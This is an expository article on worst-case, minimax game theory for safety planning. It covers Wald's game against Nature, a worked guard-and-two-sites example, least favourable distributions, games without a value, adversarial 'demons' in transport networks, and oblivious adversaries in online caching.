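# Treating the Environment as a Malicious Player in Game-Theoretic Models of Safety

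## How an environment becomes a player

Anyone who plans for safety has to make assumptions about things the plan does not control, such as the weather, a worn component or a burglar. A common assumption is that these things vary by chance, with frequencies that can be estimated. Another treats them as a single opponent in a game, who picks whichever possible event does the most harm. The mathematician Abraham Wald brought models with this malicious player into statistics in the 1940s. *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, a tutorial by Sniedovich, describes the idea's spread into engineering, economics and management. The approach now dominates robust optimisation, the branch of applied mathematics that looks for decisions that hold up when the data behind them are uncertain.

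### Policies, scenarios and harms

A table can represent a simple decision problem. Each row is a policy, a rule for acting that the decision-maker can choose. Each column is a scenario, a way the environment could turn out, and the columns together make up the scenario set. Each cell gives the harm that results from following the row's policy in the column's scenario. Some writers use payoffs instead of harms, which only changes the sign of the numbers.

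Suppose a guard can protect only one of two sites, A and B, and a strike will hit exactly one of them. The strike does 9 units of damage if it hits A when A is unguarded, 3 if it hits B when B is unguarded, and none if it hits the guarded site.

| | Strike on A | Strike on B |
|---|---|---|
| Protect A | 0 | 3 |
| Protect B | 9 | 0 |

The example derives from one by Williams (1954) in *The Compleat Strategyst*, a primer on game theory from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute whose game theorists worked mainly on military problems. In Williams's version, Blue has two installations, one worth three times as much as the other, and can defend only one. Red can attack only one. Williams counted the value that survives, which is 4 units if Blue defends the installation that Red attacks, 3 if Blue loses the lesser one, and 1 if Blue loses the greater. Counting losses instead, and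 tripling the unit, gives the guard's table. The change of unit does not affect how either side should play.

The guard does better by protecting whichever site is struck, so the table alone does not determine which one to protect. The table also omits a night with no strike and a strike on both sites. Whoever chose the scenarios ruled these out, and every conclusion drawn from the table depends on that choice. The model must still specify how the environment selects a column.

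### Who picks the scenario

The most familiar answer is a random environment, in which the scenario is drawn from a fixed probability distribution. Game theorists call such a draw a "move by nature" and assign it to an extra player who has no stake in the result, like the dealer in poker. If one strike in ten falls on A, the average loss is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 when the guard protects A and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 when the guard protects B. The guard should therefore stand at B, even though A is worth three times as much. Williams classes problems of this kind with solitaire, as one-person games, and the solution is to take the action that does best on average. The calculation assumes that the environment is indifferent, meaning that the chance of a strike falling on A stays at one in ten wherever the guard stands.

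Often nobody has such a figure. The guard may know that a strike can fall on either site but nothing about how often it falls on each. Sniedovich treats this as the defining feature of a problem of Wald's type. One scenario in the set is true, the decision-maker must act before learning which, and no scenario counts as more likely than another. The scenarios are not assumed to be equally likely either, since that would assign them probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage made the same distinction when reviewing Wald's work in 1951. According to Giocoli's *From Wald to Savage* (2011), Savage called the solution trivial where the decision-maker can attach probabilities to the possible states of the world, and the problem "newer" where that is impossible.

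A model that stops at this point is unfinished, because it describes what the guard does not know but gives no rule for choosing an action. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) used axioms to compare several candidate rules, and Sniedovich reports that experts still disagree even about small tables of this sort.

Assuming an opponent who wants to cause harm is a much stronger assumption than chance, because the column can now depend on the row. Always standing at B looked best under chance, but if the attacker finds out that the guard does this, the strike will fall on A and cause a loss of 9, the largest number in the table. The past frequency of strikes no longer helps, because an attacker who learns where the guard stands has every reason to depart from it. Williams tells the reader to assume an opponent who is intelligent and "trying to undo you", and who may discover a plan and set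 a trap for it.

### Zero-sum games

Game theory formalizes this kind of conflict as a two-player zero-sum game, in which whatever one player wins the other loses, so their gains and losses add up to zero. Williams illustrates the condition with a poker hand in which the loser pays $10 and the winner must give a tenth of it to "the cop on the corner". The winner keeps $9, so the sum is minus $1 and the game between the two is no longer zero-sum. A player is a distinct set of interests and need not be one person. Bridge is a two-player game because its four participants form two fixed partnerships.

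Each player has a list of pure strategies. A pure strategy is a complete plan that specifies what the player will do in every situation that could arise, and it need not be a good one. A player can also use a mixed strategy, which chooses among the pure strategies at random with probabilities fixed in advance. For example, a guard who tosses a coin each evening to decide between A and B is using a mixed strategy. A policy in a decision problem can be either pure or mixed.

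With mixed strategies the guard's table becomes a formula. Let *x* be the probability that the guard protects A and *y* the probability that the strike falls on A. Harm occurs only when the two miss each other, so the expected harm is

9(1 − *x*)*y* + 3*x*(1 − *y*).

The guard chooses *x* to minimize the average harm, and the opponent chooses *y* to maximize it. If the guard tosses a coin (*x* = ½), a strike on A causes 4.5 units of harm on average and a strike on B causes 1.5, so a malicious opponent strikes A.

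The central result about such games is that they have a value. *Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015) describes it as an amount that one player can guarantee as an expected gain and the other as a maximum expected loss, even if each knows the other's strategy. For the guard the value is 2.25, which the guard can secure by protecting A three nights in four.

The table lists only what the guard's side loses. Calling the guard's problem a zero-sum game adds the assumption that the attacker gains exactly that much, so a strike on an unguarded A is worth three times as much to the attacker as a strike on an unguarded B. This assumption would be false for a thief who has a buyer for the contents of B but none for the contents of A.

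### Wald's game against Nature

John von Neumann published his first paper on game theory in 1928 and a full account with the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Wald came to the subject from statistics. By 1939 he had proposed that a statistician without probabilities for the possible states of the world might choose the procedure whose greatest expected loss is smallest. This proposal did not yet include an opponent, although Giocoli notes that Wald knew von Neumann's work well from his years in Europe. Wald added the opponent in a 1945 paper, which Giocoli identifies as the first to set up a statistical problem as a "game against Nature". *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) gave the full treatment.

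One of the book's examples shows how the conversion works. A manufacturer submits a lot of goods for inspection. An unknown proportion of the units is defective, and testing them all would cost too much, so the inspector has to accept or reject the lot based on a sample. The inspector's policy, which Wald calls a decision function, fixes which units to test, when to stop testing, and which verdict to give for each possible result. Its harm is the loss from a wrong verdict plus the cost of testing. Because the sample is random, the same policy can cause different amounts of harm on the same lot, so Wald uses the expected harm, which he calls the risk.

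The risk depends on the rule and on the true proportion of defectives, but the inspector chooses only the rule. Wald treated the proportion as Nature's choice, unknown to the inspector. Once the proportion is fixed, the laws of random sampling give the probability of every possible sample, but the problem gives no probabilities for the proportion itself. Each scenario in Wald's theory is therefore a probability distribution over samples, and Nature chooses which one is true.

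Wald then drew up a dictionary between the two subjects. Its main entries are below, with the guard's problem alongside.

| Zero-sum game | Wald's decision problem | The guard |
|---|---|---|
| Player who wants a high outcome | Nature | Whoever or whatever directs the strike |
| Player who wants a low outcome | Experimenter | Guard |
| Pure strategy of the high player | True distribution | Strike on A, or strike on B |
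| Pure strategy of the low player | Decision function | Protect A, or protect B |
| Mixed strategy of the high player | Prior distribution: probabilities attached to the possible true distributions | Probability that the strike falls on A |
| Outcome | Risk | Expected harm |

The match fails in one place, which Wald pointed out. The experimenter wants the risk to be small, but "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" it. Wald still thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" for the experimenter to behave as if Nature did, because the experimenter doesn't know Nature's choice. This reason concerns only the experimenter's knowledge, and whether it is sufficient is still disputed.

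Wald wrote that even if readers did not take this attitude, game theory would still be of fundamental importance to statistics because of what it helps to prove. In Giocoli's reading, this use mattered most to Wald, who was always rather timid in defending minimising the maximum risk as practical advice.

### What the malicious player stands for

Wald's remarks contain two roles for the malicious player, and Williams's attacker has a third. The arithmetic is the same for all three, so they are easy to confuse, but they have different justifications and their results mean different things.

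The malicious player may stand for a real adversary. In Williams's example, Red is an enemy with aims and a limited force, and evidence could show that a model of Red is wrong. Red might want something other than the greatest damage, or be unable to reach one of the installations. If the model is right, its solution can be used both to advise the guard and to predict how a capable attacker will spread the strikes.

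The environment player may also represent ignorance. Williams describes a photographer, Goldy, who has an irreplaceable negative in the developing bath and cannot remember whether the developer is at full strength or diluted. Fifteen minutes is right for the full-strength solution (a score of 10) but gives a thin negative in the dilute one (6). Thirty minutes works well in the dilute solution (9) but ruins the negative in the full-strength one (2). Williams makes Nature the second player and finds that Goldy should choose at random between fifteen and thirty minutes, at odds of 7 to 4. Nobody diluted the developer to harm Goldy, and its strength does not depend on Goldy's choice. The calculation also gives odds for Nature, 3 to 8 in favour of dilution, but these only describe the mixture that would leave Goldy worst off and are not evidence about what is in the bath.

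Even a person can fill this role. In another of Williams's examples, Sam must decide whether to arrive early or late to meet Gena outside a music hall, without knowing which she will do. Gena has no wish to spoil Sam's evening, and Williams says that she "plays the role of Nature" and that the odds the calculation assigns to her are of only academic interest. Whether the other side is an adversary or a stand-in for ignorance depends on whether it is trying to do harm, not on whether it is human.

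The last use of the malicious player is in proofs. For example, one might claim that a guard who always protects A never suffers harm greater than 3. A quick way to prove this for every scenario in the set is to imagine an opponent who does the worst thing available, which is to strike B, and note that the harm is 3. If the worst scenario stays within the bound, all of them do. The proof doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, so it would be just as sound if the strikes were lightning.

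Wald (1949), in an article also called *Statistical Decision Functions*, used theorems about zero-sum games to prove that, under weak conditions, a decision function with the smallest possible maximum risk exists. The book also includes a result about Bayes solutions, which are decision functions that have the lowest average risk for some prior distribution. Under very general conditions, for any decision function that is not a Bayes solution, some Bayes solution does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. A statistician can accept that theorem while thinking Nature harmless and without believing in any prior. The game can also make a good rule easier to find. Lyapunov, in *Statistical game*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, points out that it is sometimes easier to solve the problem from Nature's side, by looking for the mixture that is worst for the statistician,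 than to look for the statistician's best rule directly.

A reader cannot tell from the formula alone which of these jobs the opponent is doing, or whether there is an opponent at all. Sniedovich gives the example of the mathematician James Joseph Sylvester's 1857 problem of finding the smallest circle that encloses a given set of points. The solver picks the centre that minimises the distance to the farthest point. This is the same kind of minimum over maxima that the guard faces, even though the solver knows where every point is and none of them is a threat.

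## What the worst-case assumption guarantees

Protecting A three nights in four limits the guard's average loss to 2.25, and no other policy guarantees a lower average loss. Showing why takes a little notation.

Let *H*(*p*, *s*) be the expected harm when the decision-maker follows policy *p* and the true scenario is *s*. "Expected" here means averaged over the policy's own randomisation and, in Wald's problems, over the luck of the sample. The worst-case harm of a policy is the largest of these numbers:

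*W*(*p*) = max over *s* of *H*(*p*, *s*).

A minimax policy is one that makes *W*(*p*) as small as possible, and the minimax value is the worst-case harm that remains:

*V* = min over *p* of *W*(*p*) = min over *p* of max over *s* of *H*(*p*, *s*).

Karlin and Peres call such a policy a "safety strategy".

### A bound that needs no probabilities

If a policy *p* has expected harm *H*(*p*, *s*) of at most *v* in every scenario *s*, then its expected harm is at most *v* under every probability distribution over those scenarios, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. Let *q*(*s*) be the probability of scenario *s*. The policy's average harm is the sum of *q*(*s*)*H*(*p*, *s*) over all the scenarios. Replacing each *H*(*p*, *s*) by *v* cannot lower the sum, and because the probabilities add up to 1, the new sum is exactly *v*.

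A guard who always protects A loses 2.7 on average if one strike in ten falls on A, and 1.5 if half of them do. The average loss can't exceed 3 at any frequency, so the guard can rely on that bound without knowing the frequency or having any record of past strikes.

Conversely, a bound that holds for every distribution also holds for every scenario, because a distribution can put all its probability on a single scenario. An opponent who can choose any mixture of scenarios is no more dangerous than one who must choose a single scenario, so we only need to check the table's columns, not the infinitely many mixtures of them.

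The guarantee also holds if the distribution changes every night, even in response to where the guard stood on earlier nights. As long as each night's strike doesn't depend on that night's draw, each night's expected harm is at most *v*, and so is the expected average over any number of nights.

### Solving the guard's game

The first step is to check whether a pure policy is good enough. Always protecting A has a worst case of 3 and always protecting B has a worst case of 9, so the best pure policy limits the loss to 3. An attacker who always strikes the same site is guaranteed only 0, because the guard might be there. If these two figures were equal, the table would have what Williams calls a saddle-point, and the guard could announce a fixed post without losing anything. Williams puts the chance of a saddle-point at about one in ten for a four-by-four table of random numbers.

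Here the figures are 3 and 0, so the guard should consider randomizing between A and B. If the guard protects A with probability *x*, the expected harm is 9(1 − *x*) units from a strike on A and 3*x* units from a strike on B.

| Probability of protecting A | Strike on A | Strike on B | Worst-case harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
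| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Raising *x* lowers the harm from a strike on A and raises the harm from a strike on B, so the worst-case harm is smallest where the two are equal. Setting 9(1 − *x*) = 3*x* gives *x* = 3/4 and a harm of 2.25 from either strike. The average harm is therefore 2.25 whatever the probability of each strike.

Equalising the harms is a shortcut that works only when there is no saddle-point. Suppose guarding B made a strike there worse, so that it did 4 units of damage instead of the 3 it still does with the guard at A. The equations would then give *x* = 5/8 and a harm of 3.375 in both scenarios. Always protecting A would still have a worst case of 3, so randomising this way would be worse than not randomising. Williams warns readers about this error.

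The benefit of randomising depends on the payoff table. For the guard, it cuts the worst case by a quarter. In one of Williams's military examples, one of two bombers carries the bomb, and randomising which one raises the carrier's chance of survival from 80 to 86⅔ per cent. In a finger-pointing game, randomising raises one player's guaranteed winnings from 10 cents a round to about 41.

### The least favourable distribution

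The problem can also be worked from the other side, by supposing that the guard knows *y*, the probability that the strike falls on A. The expected loss is then 3(1 − *y*) from protecting A and 9*y* from protecting B, and the guard chooses the option with the smaller loss. At *y* = 1/2, the smaller loss is 1.5. It reaches its maximum of 2.25 at *y* = 1/4, where the two losses are equal. This is the least favourable distribution, because the guard's best reply to it has a higher expected loss than the best reply to any other.

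Under the worst distribution, only a quarter of strikes fall on A, the more valuable site. Expected losses are greatest when the guard has no reason to prefer either post. Since A is worth three times as much as B, a one-in-four chance of a strike on A balances a three-in-four chance of a strike on B. If most strikes fell on A, the guard would stay there, and the only losses would come from the few strikes on B.

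Like the odds for Nature in Goldy's darkroom, the one-in-four probability of a strike on A is not an estimate. If an unguarded A lost 6 units instead of 9, the least favourable probability would rise to one in three, even though nothing about the strikes had changed. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) contrasts this kind of prior with an ordinary one, which describes a decision-maker's beliefs and carries over from one problem to the next. A least favourable prior depends on the criterion and on the rules available to the decision-maker, and it may not be unique.

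### Why the two calculations agree

The guard's best ceiling and the worst distribution's floor are both 2.25. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that they agree for every finite table, provided that both sides can mix. Writing *H*(*p*, *q*) for the average harm of policy *p* under distribution *q*, the theorem is

min over *p* of max over *q* of *H*(*p*, *q*) = max over *q* of min over *p* of *H*(*p*, *q*).

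Half of this is easy, and it is useful even to someone who never solves the game. For any policy *p* and any distribution *q*,

(least harm any policy achieves against *q*) ≤ *H*(*p*, *q*) ≤ (worst-case harm of *p*).

The left-hand side depends only on *q* and the right-hand side only on *p*, so every policy gives an upper bound on the minimax value and every distribution gives a lower bound. Always protecting A shows that the value is at most 3, and a distribution that strikes A and B with equal probability shows that it is at least 1.5. Better choices narrow the gap. Protecting A with probability 0.8 has a worst-case expected loss of 2.4, while a distribution that strikes A with probability 0.3 gives the guard an expected loss of at least 2.1 under any policy. These two bounds show that the policy is within 0.3 of the best possible guarantee, which may be enough when a problem is too big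 to solve exactly.

The hard half is that the bounds can always meet. A picture of the guard's game shows why. Plot each policy as a point, with its harm from a strike on A as the horizontal coordinate and its harm from a strike on B as the vertical one. Always protecting A is the point (0, 3) and always protecting B is (9, 0). Mixing fills in the straight segment between them. Now draw a square with one corner at the origin and enlarge it until it touches the segment, which happens at (2.25, 2.25). The line through the segment keeps the square on one side, and its equation is

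¼ × (harm from a strike on A) + ¾ × (harm from a strike on B) = 2.25.

The weights in this equation are the least favourable distribution. With more scenarios the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and Karlin and Peres's proof uses a theorem that such a separating plane exists. Without mixing there would be only the two endpoints.

Wald explains that the equality is also why neither side gains by learning the other's minimax strategy. Williams turns this into a rule about secrecy. The guard can let the attacker know the three-to-one odds and every past posting, and needs to hide only the next posting.

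### Infinitely many scenarios

Von Neumann's theorem covers games with finite payoff tables, which statistical problems seldom have, since an unknown average, for instance, could be any number in a range. Wald extended the theorem to games in which a finite list can stand in for all of a player's strategies. For any tolerance, every strategy must have a counterpart on some finite list that gives the same outcomes to within that tolerance, whatever the other side does. The infinite game then differs from a finite one by no more than the tolerance, and because the tolerance can be made as small as we like, the theorem holds for the infinite game too. Dulmage and Peck, in *Certain Infinite Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, credit Wald with a simpler case: any game with bounded outcomes has a value if one player has only finitely many pure strategies. A game in which a guard chooses between two posts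 therefore has a value even if the attacker has infinitely many kinds of strike, so long as the damage has a limit.

Wald also proved that, under weak conditions, a minimax policy is the best reply to a least favourable distribution. The argument is short. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) uses it for someone who must decide from test data whether to adopt a measure whose effect may be good or bad. Harm there is regret, meaning the harm beyond the least that any policy could have achieved in the same scenario. Take a minimax policy and a least favourable distribution, in a game with value *V*. Then

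*V* = (least average harm against the distribution) ≤ (minimax policy's average harm against it) ≤ (minimax policy's worst-case harm) = *V*.

Both ends equal *V*, so everything between them does too. Therefore no policy does better against the least favourable distribution than the minimax policy does.

A best reply to the least favourable distribution need not be minimax. When a quarter of the strikes fall on A, always protecting A and always protecting B both give an average harm of 2.25. Both are best replies to this least favourable distribution, but their worst-case harms are 3 and 9 respectively. Finding the worst distribution and then optimising against it can therefore produce a policy with a poor guarantee. Wald gives a check that prevents this. If a best reply's worst-case harm is no greater than its average harm against the distribution, the reply is minimax and the distribution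 is least favourable.

Wald also proved that a least favourable distribution gives no weight to scenarios in which the minimax policy leads to less harm than in its worst case. If the guard's table had a third column for a quiet night, with no harm in either row, that column would get probability zero, however common quiet nights really were.

Wald needed more assumptions to show that a least favourable distribution exists than to show that a minimax policy does. The main addition is that the scenario set must be compact, which means roughly that a sequence of scenarios can't approach a limit that the set leaves out. Without a least favourable distribution, Wald could show only that there is a sequence of distributions against which the minimax policy comes closer and closer to being a best reply. *Bayesimax Theory* (2025) derives a least favourable distribution from Maurice Sion's 1958 minimax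 theorem, and it also needs a compact set, in this case of distributions.

### Games without a value

Wald's own example shows that some conditions are necessary. Two players each name a positive integer, and whoever names the larger one wins a unit from the other. A tie pays nothing. For any probability distribution a player uses, there is a number *N* large enough that the player's choice will be smaller than *N* at least 99 per cent of the time. An opponent who knows the distribution can name *N* and win at least that often, and the same argument works for any figure short of certainty. So no policy has a worst-case harm below 1, and the environment has no distribution that guarantees a harm above −1, which leaves a gap between the upper and lower bounds.

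The weighted-average argument still holds here, but the only ceiling it gives is 1, which is already the most anyone can lose. The ceiling is this high because there is no largest integer. If neither player could name a number above a million, both would name a million and the value would be 0.

Some theorists have tried to solve Wald's game by widening the definition of a mixed strategy. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, allow "finitely additive" probabilities, which can spread a total probability of 1 over the integers while giving each single integer a probability of zero. They prove that every game with bounded payoffs then has an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. But in Wald's game, the first player's equilibrium payoff can be anything from −1 to 1. If we count only equilibria that are limits of finite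 versions of the game, the payoff is −1, 0 or 1, depending on which player is better at naming large numbers. Capraro (2011), in *Solution of Wald's game using loadings and allowed strategies*, notes a related problem, that the value under such probabilities depends on the order in which one averages over the two players' choices, and restricts the strategies so that the game is fair. These results are little use to someone who wants a guarantee, because an equilibrium payoff could lie anywhere between the best and worst outcomes.

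A gap between what the two players can guarantee can arise even without infinitely large numbers. Khan and colleagues also discuss a game by Sion and Philip Wolfe in which both players choose a number between 0 and 1, but the payoff jumps at certain combinations. One player can guarantee a payoff of only 1/3, while the other cannot guarantee a loss below 3/7. Jean Ville proved in 1938 that this gap cannot occur when the payoff is continuous on the same range.

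A game can also have a value that no policy attains. Wald describes a game with a single scenario and an endless list of choices, whose harms are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The value is 0, though every choice does some harm. This hardly matters in practice, since a choice far enough down the list brings the harm as close to 0 as anyone could want.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

The bound holds even if the game is not zero-sum, because the proof does not use the attacker's gains. The model must still correctly specify the set of scenarios, the harms and what the attacker knows.

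The guarantee holds only if the true scenario is in the set considered. The guard's table leaves out a strike on both sites at once, which would do 3 units of damage if the guard were at A and 9 if the guard were at B. Against this strike, protecting A three nights in four allows 4.5 units of damage on average, twice the supposed ceiling. Adding a column for the double strike changes the minimax policy to protecting A every night and raises the value to 3. The guard could not have discovered the omission from the original calculation. Wald's theory has the same dependence, since it takes the class of possible distributions as given.

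The table must also measure the harm that matters. If an unguarded A would lose 15 units, protecting it three nights in four allows an expected loss of 3.75. A subtler error is to consider only the average loss. If the strikes all fall on A, a guard with a ceiling of 2.25 loses nothing on three nights in four and 9 on the fourth, and a single loss of 9 might put the owner out of business. Williams illustrates the problem with a choice between a gamble for 1 unit and a gamble for 1,000, which have equal averages but are not equally easy to survive. Entering each outcome at its real value to the player fixes this. If losing A is as bad as losing 27 units, the guard should protect it nine nights in ten, and the ceiling becomes 2.7 on the new scale. Williams points out that a game corrected in this way will probably no longer be zero-sum. That makes the attacker harder to predict, but the guard's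 bound still holds.

Finally, the bound holds only if the attacker knows no more than the model allows. The attacker may know the table, the odds and the whole history of postings, but not where the guard is standing tonight. More precisely, the proof requires the strike to be independent of the draw, and this can fail even when nobody is watching. Suppose it rains one night in four, and the guard chooses a site by the weather, standing at B when it rains and at A when it is dry. This gives the correct odds, but if the danger is lightning that hits A in the rain and fire that breaks out at B in dry weather, every strike will fall on the unguarded site.

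## Specifying the opponent: what it can do, what it knows and what it wants

The guard's ceiling of 2.25 holds against an attacker who can make one strike, knows the guard's odds but not tonight's post, and wants to do as much damage as possible. If any of these assumptions changes, the guard may need a different policy, and calling the attacker "malicious" specifies only its aim, and only loosely. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, similarly classifies attacks on machine-learning systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In a table like the guard's, the attacker's capabilities determine the columns, its aim determines the numbers in the cells, and its knowledge determines what its choice of column can depend on.

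### Powers

If the opponent can do anything, a planner has little basis for choosing between policies. For example, if every road in a country might close tonight, the choice of route hardly matters. Modellers therefore limit how many things can go wrong at once, how badly each can go wrong, or both. Loosening a limit adds scenarios, which can never lower the minimax value, because each policy's worst case is then the maximum over a larger set of scenarios.

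Transport researchers have studied the effect of such limits in some detail. *A game theory approach to measuring the performance reliability of transport networks* (Bell, 2000) describes a game between a traveller who tries to keep the cost of a trip low and an "evil entity" that sets the condition of each link, or stretch of road, to raise that cost. Earlier methods needed statistics on how often links were slow or blocked, which planners often lacked. In *The use of game theory to measure the vulnerability of stochastic networks* (Bell, 2003), each link has a normal cost and a failed cost, and the opponent, a "virtual network tester", can fail only one link.

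Let *pᵢ* be the probability that the traveller uses link *i*, *cᵢ* its normal cost, *Lᵢ* the extra cost if it fails, and *qᵢ* the probability that the tester fails it. Schmöcker and Fonzone (2015), in *Decision Principles for Routing Strategies*, write the expected cost of a trip as

Σ *pᵢcᵢ* + Σ *pᵢqᵢLᵢ*.

The probabilities *qᵢ* add up to 1, so the tester does best by failing a link where *pᵢLᵢ* is largest. The traveller then has to minimise the normal cost plus the largest *pᵢLᵢ*. A computer can solve this problem quickly, even for a big network, as long as the costs don't depend on traffic.

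An example with two roads shows how this works. The fast road normally takes 20 minutes, but a failure adds 40 minutes. The slow road takes 30 minutes, and a failure adds only 10.

| | Fast road fails | Slow road fails |
|---|---|---|
| Take the fast road | 60 | 20 |
| Take the slow road | 30 | 40 |

The worst case is 60 minutes if the traveller always takes the fast road and 40 if they always take the slow one. If the traveller takes the fast road with probability *p*, the average trip lasts 20*p* + 30(1 − *p*) minutes plus the larger of 40*p* and 10(1 − *p*), the average delays from failing the fast and slow roads. These delays are equal at *p* = 1/5, where the average trip is 36 minutes whichever road fails. The traveller mostly uses the slow road, but a tester who fails it every time causes no delay on the occasional trip by the fast one. These odds depend only on the delays, so the traveller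 would still use the fast road for one trip in five if it normally took 15 minutes instead of 20.

The traveller's best policy depends on how many roads the tester can fail. If the tester can't fail either road, the traveller always takes the fast one, at 20 minutes a trip. If the tester can fail both, the traveller always takes the slow one, at 40 minutes. Randomising helps only when the tester can fail one road but not both. The traveller also loses time by assuming the wrong limit, since the one-in-five policy averages 28 minutes when nothing fails and 44 when both roads do.

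Schmöcker and Fonzone found the same pattern in a network with 12 links and six possible routes. If no links can fail, the traveller takes the shortest route at a cost of about 21, although that route would have the highest cost if every link failed. If the opponent can fail one link, the best policy is a mixture of routes that costs about 44. If it can fail all 12, the traveller takes the single route with the smallest total of normal costs and losses, about 124.

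They also tried a "choosy" opponent who can strike all 12 links but attacks only those that the traveller uses at least half the time. The traveller responds by using each link no more than about half the time, and the cost falls to about 86. A rule about when an opponent will act can therefore matter as much as a limit on how many things it can break.

A model can also limit how much of an attack succeeds. In *Game Theoretic Stochastic Routing for Fault Tolerance and Security in Computer Networks*, Bohacek, Hespanha and colleagues study an attacker who tries to intercept data packets crossing a network. In one version, the attacker chooses a single link before the packets are sent and catches a given share of those that cross it. The lowest interception probability that the router can guarantee is 1 divided by the network's maximum flow, which is the most traffic the network could carry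 if each link's capacity were 1 divided by the share the attacker can catch there. In a network of three separate one-link routes, the router can hold interception to one packet in three if the attacker catches everything on the chosen link, or one in six if the attacker catches half.

In another version, the attacker can listen on one outgoing link at every node of the network, but again catches only a share of the traffic. Bohacek and colleagues want the model to reflect that many simultaneous failures are unlikely and that an attacker's resources are limited. They don't present either attacker as realistic.

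### Several demons

A model that allows several failures must also specify whether a single opponent chooses them all. Transport researchers often call the opponent a demon. *Link-Based Multi-Class Hazmat Routing-Scheduling Problem* (Szeto, Farahani and Sumalee, 2017), which deals with lorries carrying dangerous goods, defines a demon as an imaginary evil entity that causes an incident on exactly one link. Earlier models with several demons let each choose a link independently. Szeto objects in *Cooperative Game Approaches to Measuring Network Reliability Considering Paradoxes* that such a model can miss the worst case, which the demons were meant to find.

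In Szeto's example, 8,000 travellers divide themselves among three identical roads. A hit from a demon halves a road's capacity, and further hits on the same road have no effect. If three demons each pick a road at random, any given road is left undamaged with probability (2/3)³, or 8/27. The demons would do more harm by each hitting a different road, because random choices sometimes waste hits on a road that is already damaged.

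All three demons want the same thing, but without coordination they may not spread out. Szeto finds seven equilibria, and the demons spread out in six of them. In the seventh they all choose at random, and none of them can do better by changing strategy alone. A planner who solves the game once may find this equilibrium and mistake it for the worst case.

Szeto measures harm as each demon's equal share of the travellers' total expected cost. The share is $35,797 when all three demons choose at random, $36,675 when two of them coordinate, and $43,280 when all three do. The paper's cost formula reproduces the first two figures but gives about $39,300 for the third, so full coordination probably raises the cost by a tenth rather than a fifth. Either way, modelling the demons as independent understates the worst case. The guard's game avoids this problem because a single opponent picks the whole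 scenario.

Nobody has a good rule for how many demons to assume. Szeto calls this a very important open question that would take extensive data on past incidents to answer. Szeto and colleagues let the user choose the number and suggest more demons for a more risk-averse user. The choice therefore depends partly on the user's attitude to risk, but it also depends on how the user believes failures occur. One demon is reasonable if failures are rare and unrelated. But failures can share a cause, as in Schmöcker and Fonzone's examples of snowfall that closes all the roads in part of Sweden and terrorists who strike several places at once. Assuming only one demon in such cases would leave out the scenarios that matter most.

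### Knowledge

The attacker knows the probability of each choice the guard might make, but not which one the guard has randomly drawn. Computer scientists call such an opponent an oblivious adversary. *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) describes this adversary as a theoretical construct rather than a real opponent.

Suppose that the attacker now posts a lookout, who reports where the guard is standing before the strike. When the guard is at A the attacker hits B and does 3 units of damage, and when the guard is at B the attacker hits A and does 9. If the guard protects A with probability *x*, the expected harm is

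3*x* + 9(1 − *x*) = 9 − 6*x*.

This loss falls as *x* rises to 1, so the guard should always protect A, and the value of the game rises from 2.25 to 3. Under the old policy of protecting A three nights in four, the guard would now lose 4.5 on average, twice as much as before.

Randomising is useless against an opponent who sees the draw in any game of this kind. The opponent's reply turns each post into its own worst case, and the policy's expected harm is the average of those worst cases. An average can't be lower than the smallest number in it, so some fixed post does at least as well. The general inequality, which appears in *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* (2021), is

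max over *s* of the average harm ≤ average of the max over *s* of the harm,

where the averages run over the policy's random draws. The left side is what an oblivious opponent can inflict and the right side is what an opponent with a lookout can inflict.

A lookout may also be unreliable. Suppose that the attacker sees the guard's post with probability *k* each night and otherwise knows only the odds. A guard who protects A three nights in four then loses 2.25 + 2.25*k* on average, while one who always protects A still loses at most 3. These losses are equal at *k* = 1/3, and no other mixture does better than the better of the two. The guard should therefore randomise while *k* is below 1/3 and always protect A when it is higher.

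The same issue arises when an attacker can see fixed defences. In *Improving reliability through multi-path routing and link defence*, Kanturska, Schmoecker and colleagues (2008) used an example based in London to study how to protect roads against incidents ranging from demonstrations to terrorist attacks. They found that the visibility of the protection significantly changed its expected benefit. An attacker who can see a barrier will look for a road without one instead of wasting the attack, as they might if the barrier were hidden.

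### When the opponent sees only the past

An opponent may also see earlier draws but not the next one. The guard's ceiling already allows for this, but this knowledge matters much more when past decisions affect the present.

Online algorithms, which must handle requests one at a time without knowing what comes next, are a standard case. A computer's cache, for example, is a small, fast memory with room for *K* pages of data. When a requested page isn't in the cache, the request counts as a miss, and the algorithm must remove another page to make room. Computer scientists judge such an algorithm by its competitive ratio. A ratio of *c* means that the number of misses is at most *c* times that of the best plan made with full knowledge of the requests, plus a fixed constant.

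If a computer has *K* + 1 pages and its cache holds *K* of them, one page is always missing from the cache. An opponent who knows which one can request it every time, so the algorithm has to load a page on every request. Someone who knew the whole sequence in advance could always remove the page that would be requested furthest in the future, and would have to load a page at most once in *K* requests. The algorithm therefore loads at least *K* times as many pages. An oblivious opponent knows the algorithm but has to write out all the requests beforehand, so it can't be sure which page is missing if the algorithm removes pages at random.

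*On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) reports that no deterministic algorithm can achieve a ratio below *K*, while the best randomised algorithm achieves 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*K* against an oblivious adversary. With room for 100 pages, the deterministic ratio is at least 100 and the best randomised ratio is about 5.2.

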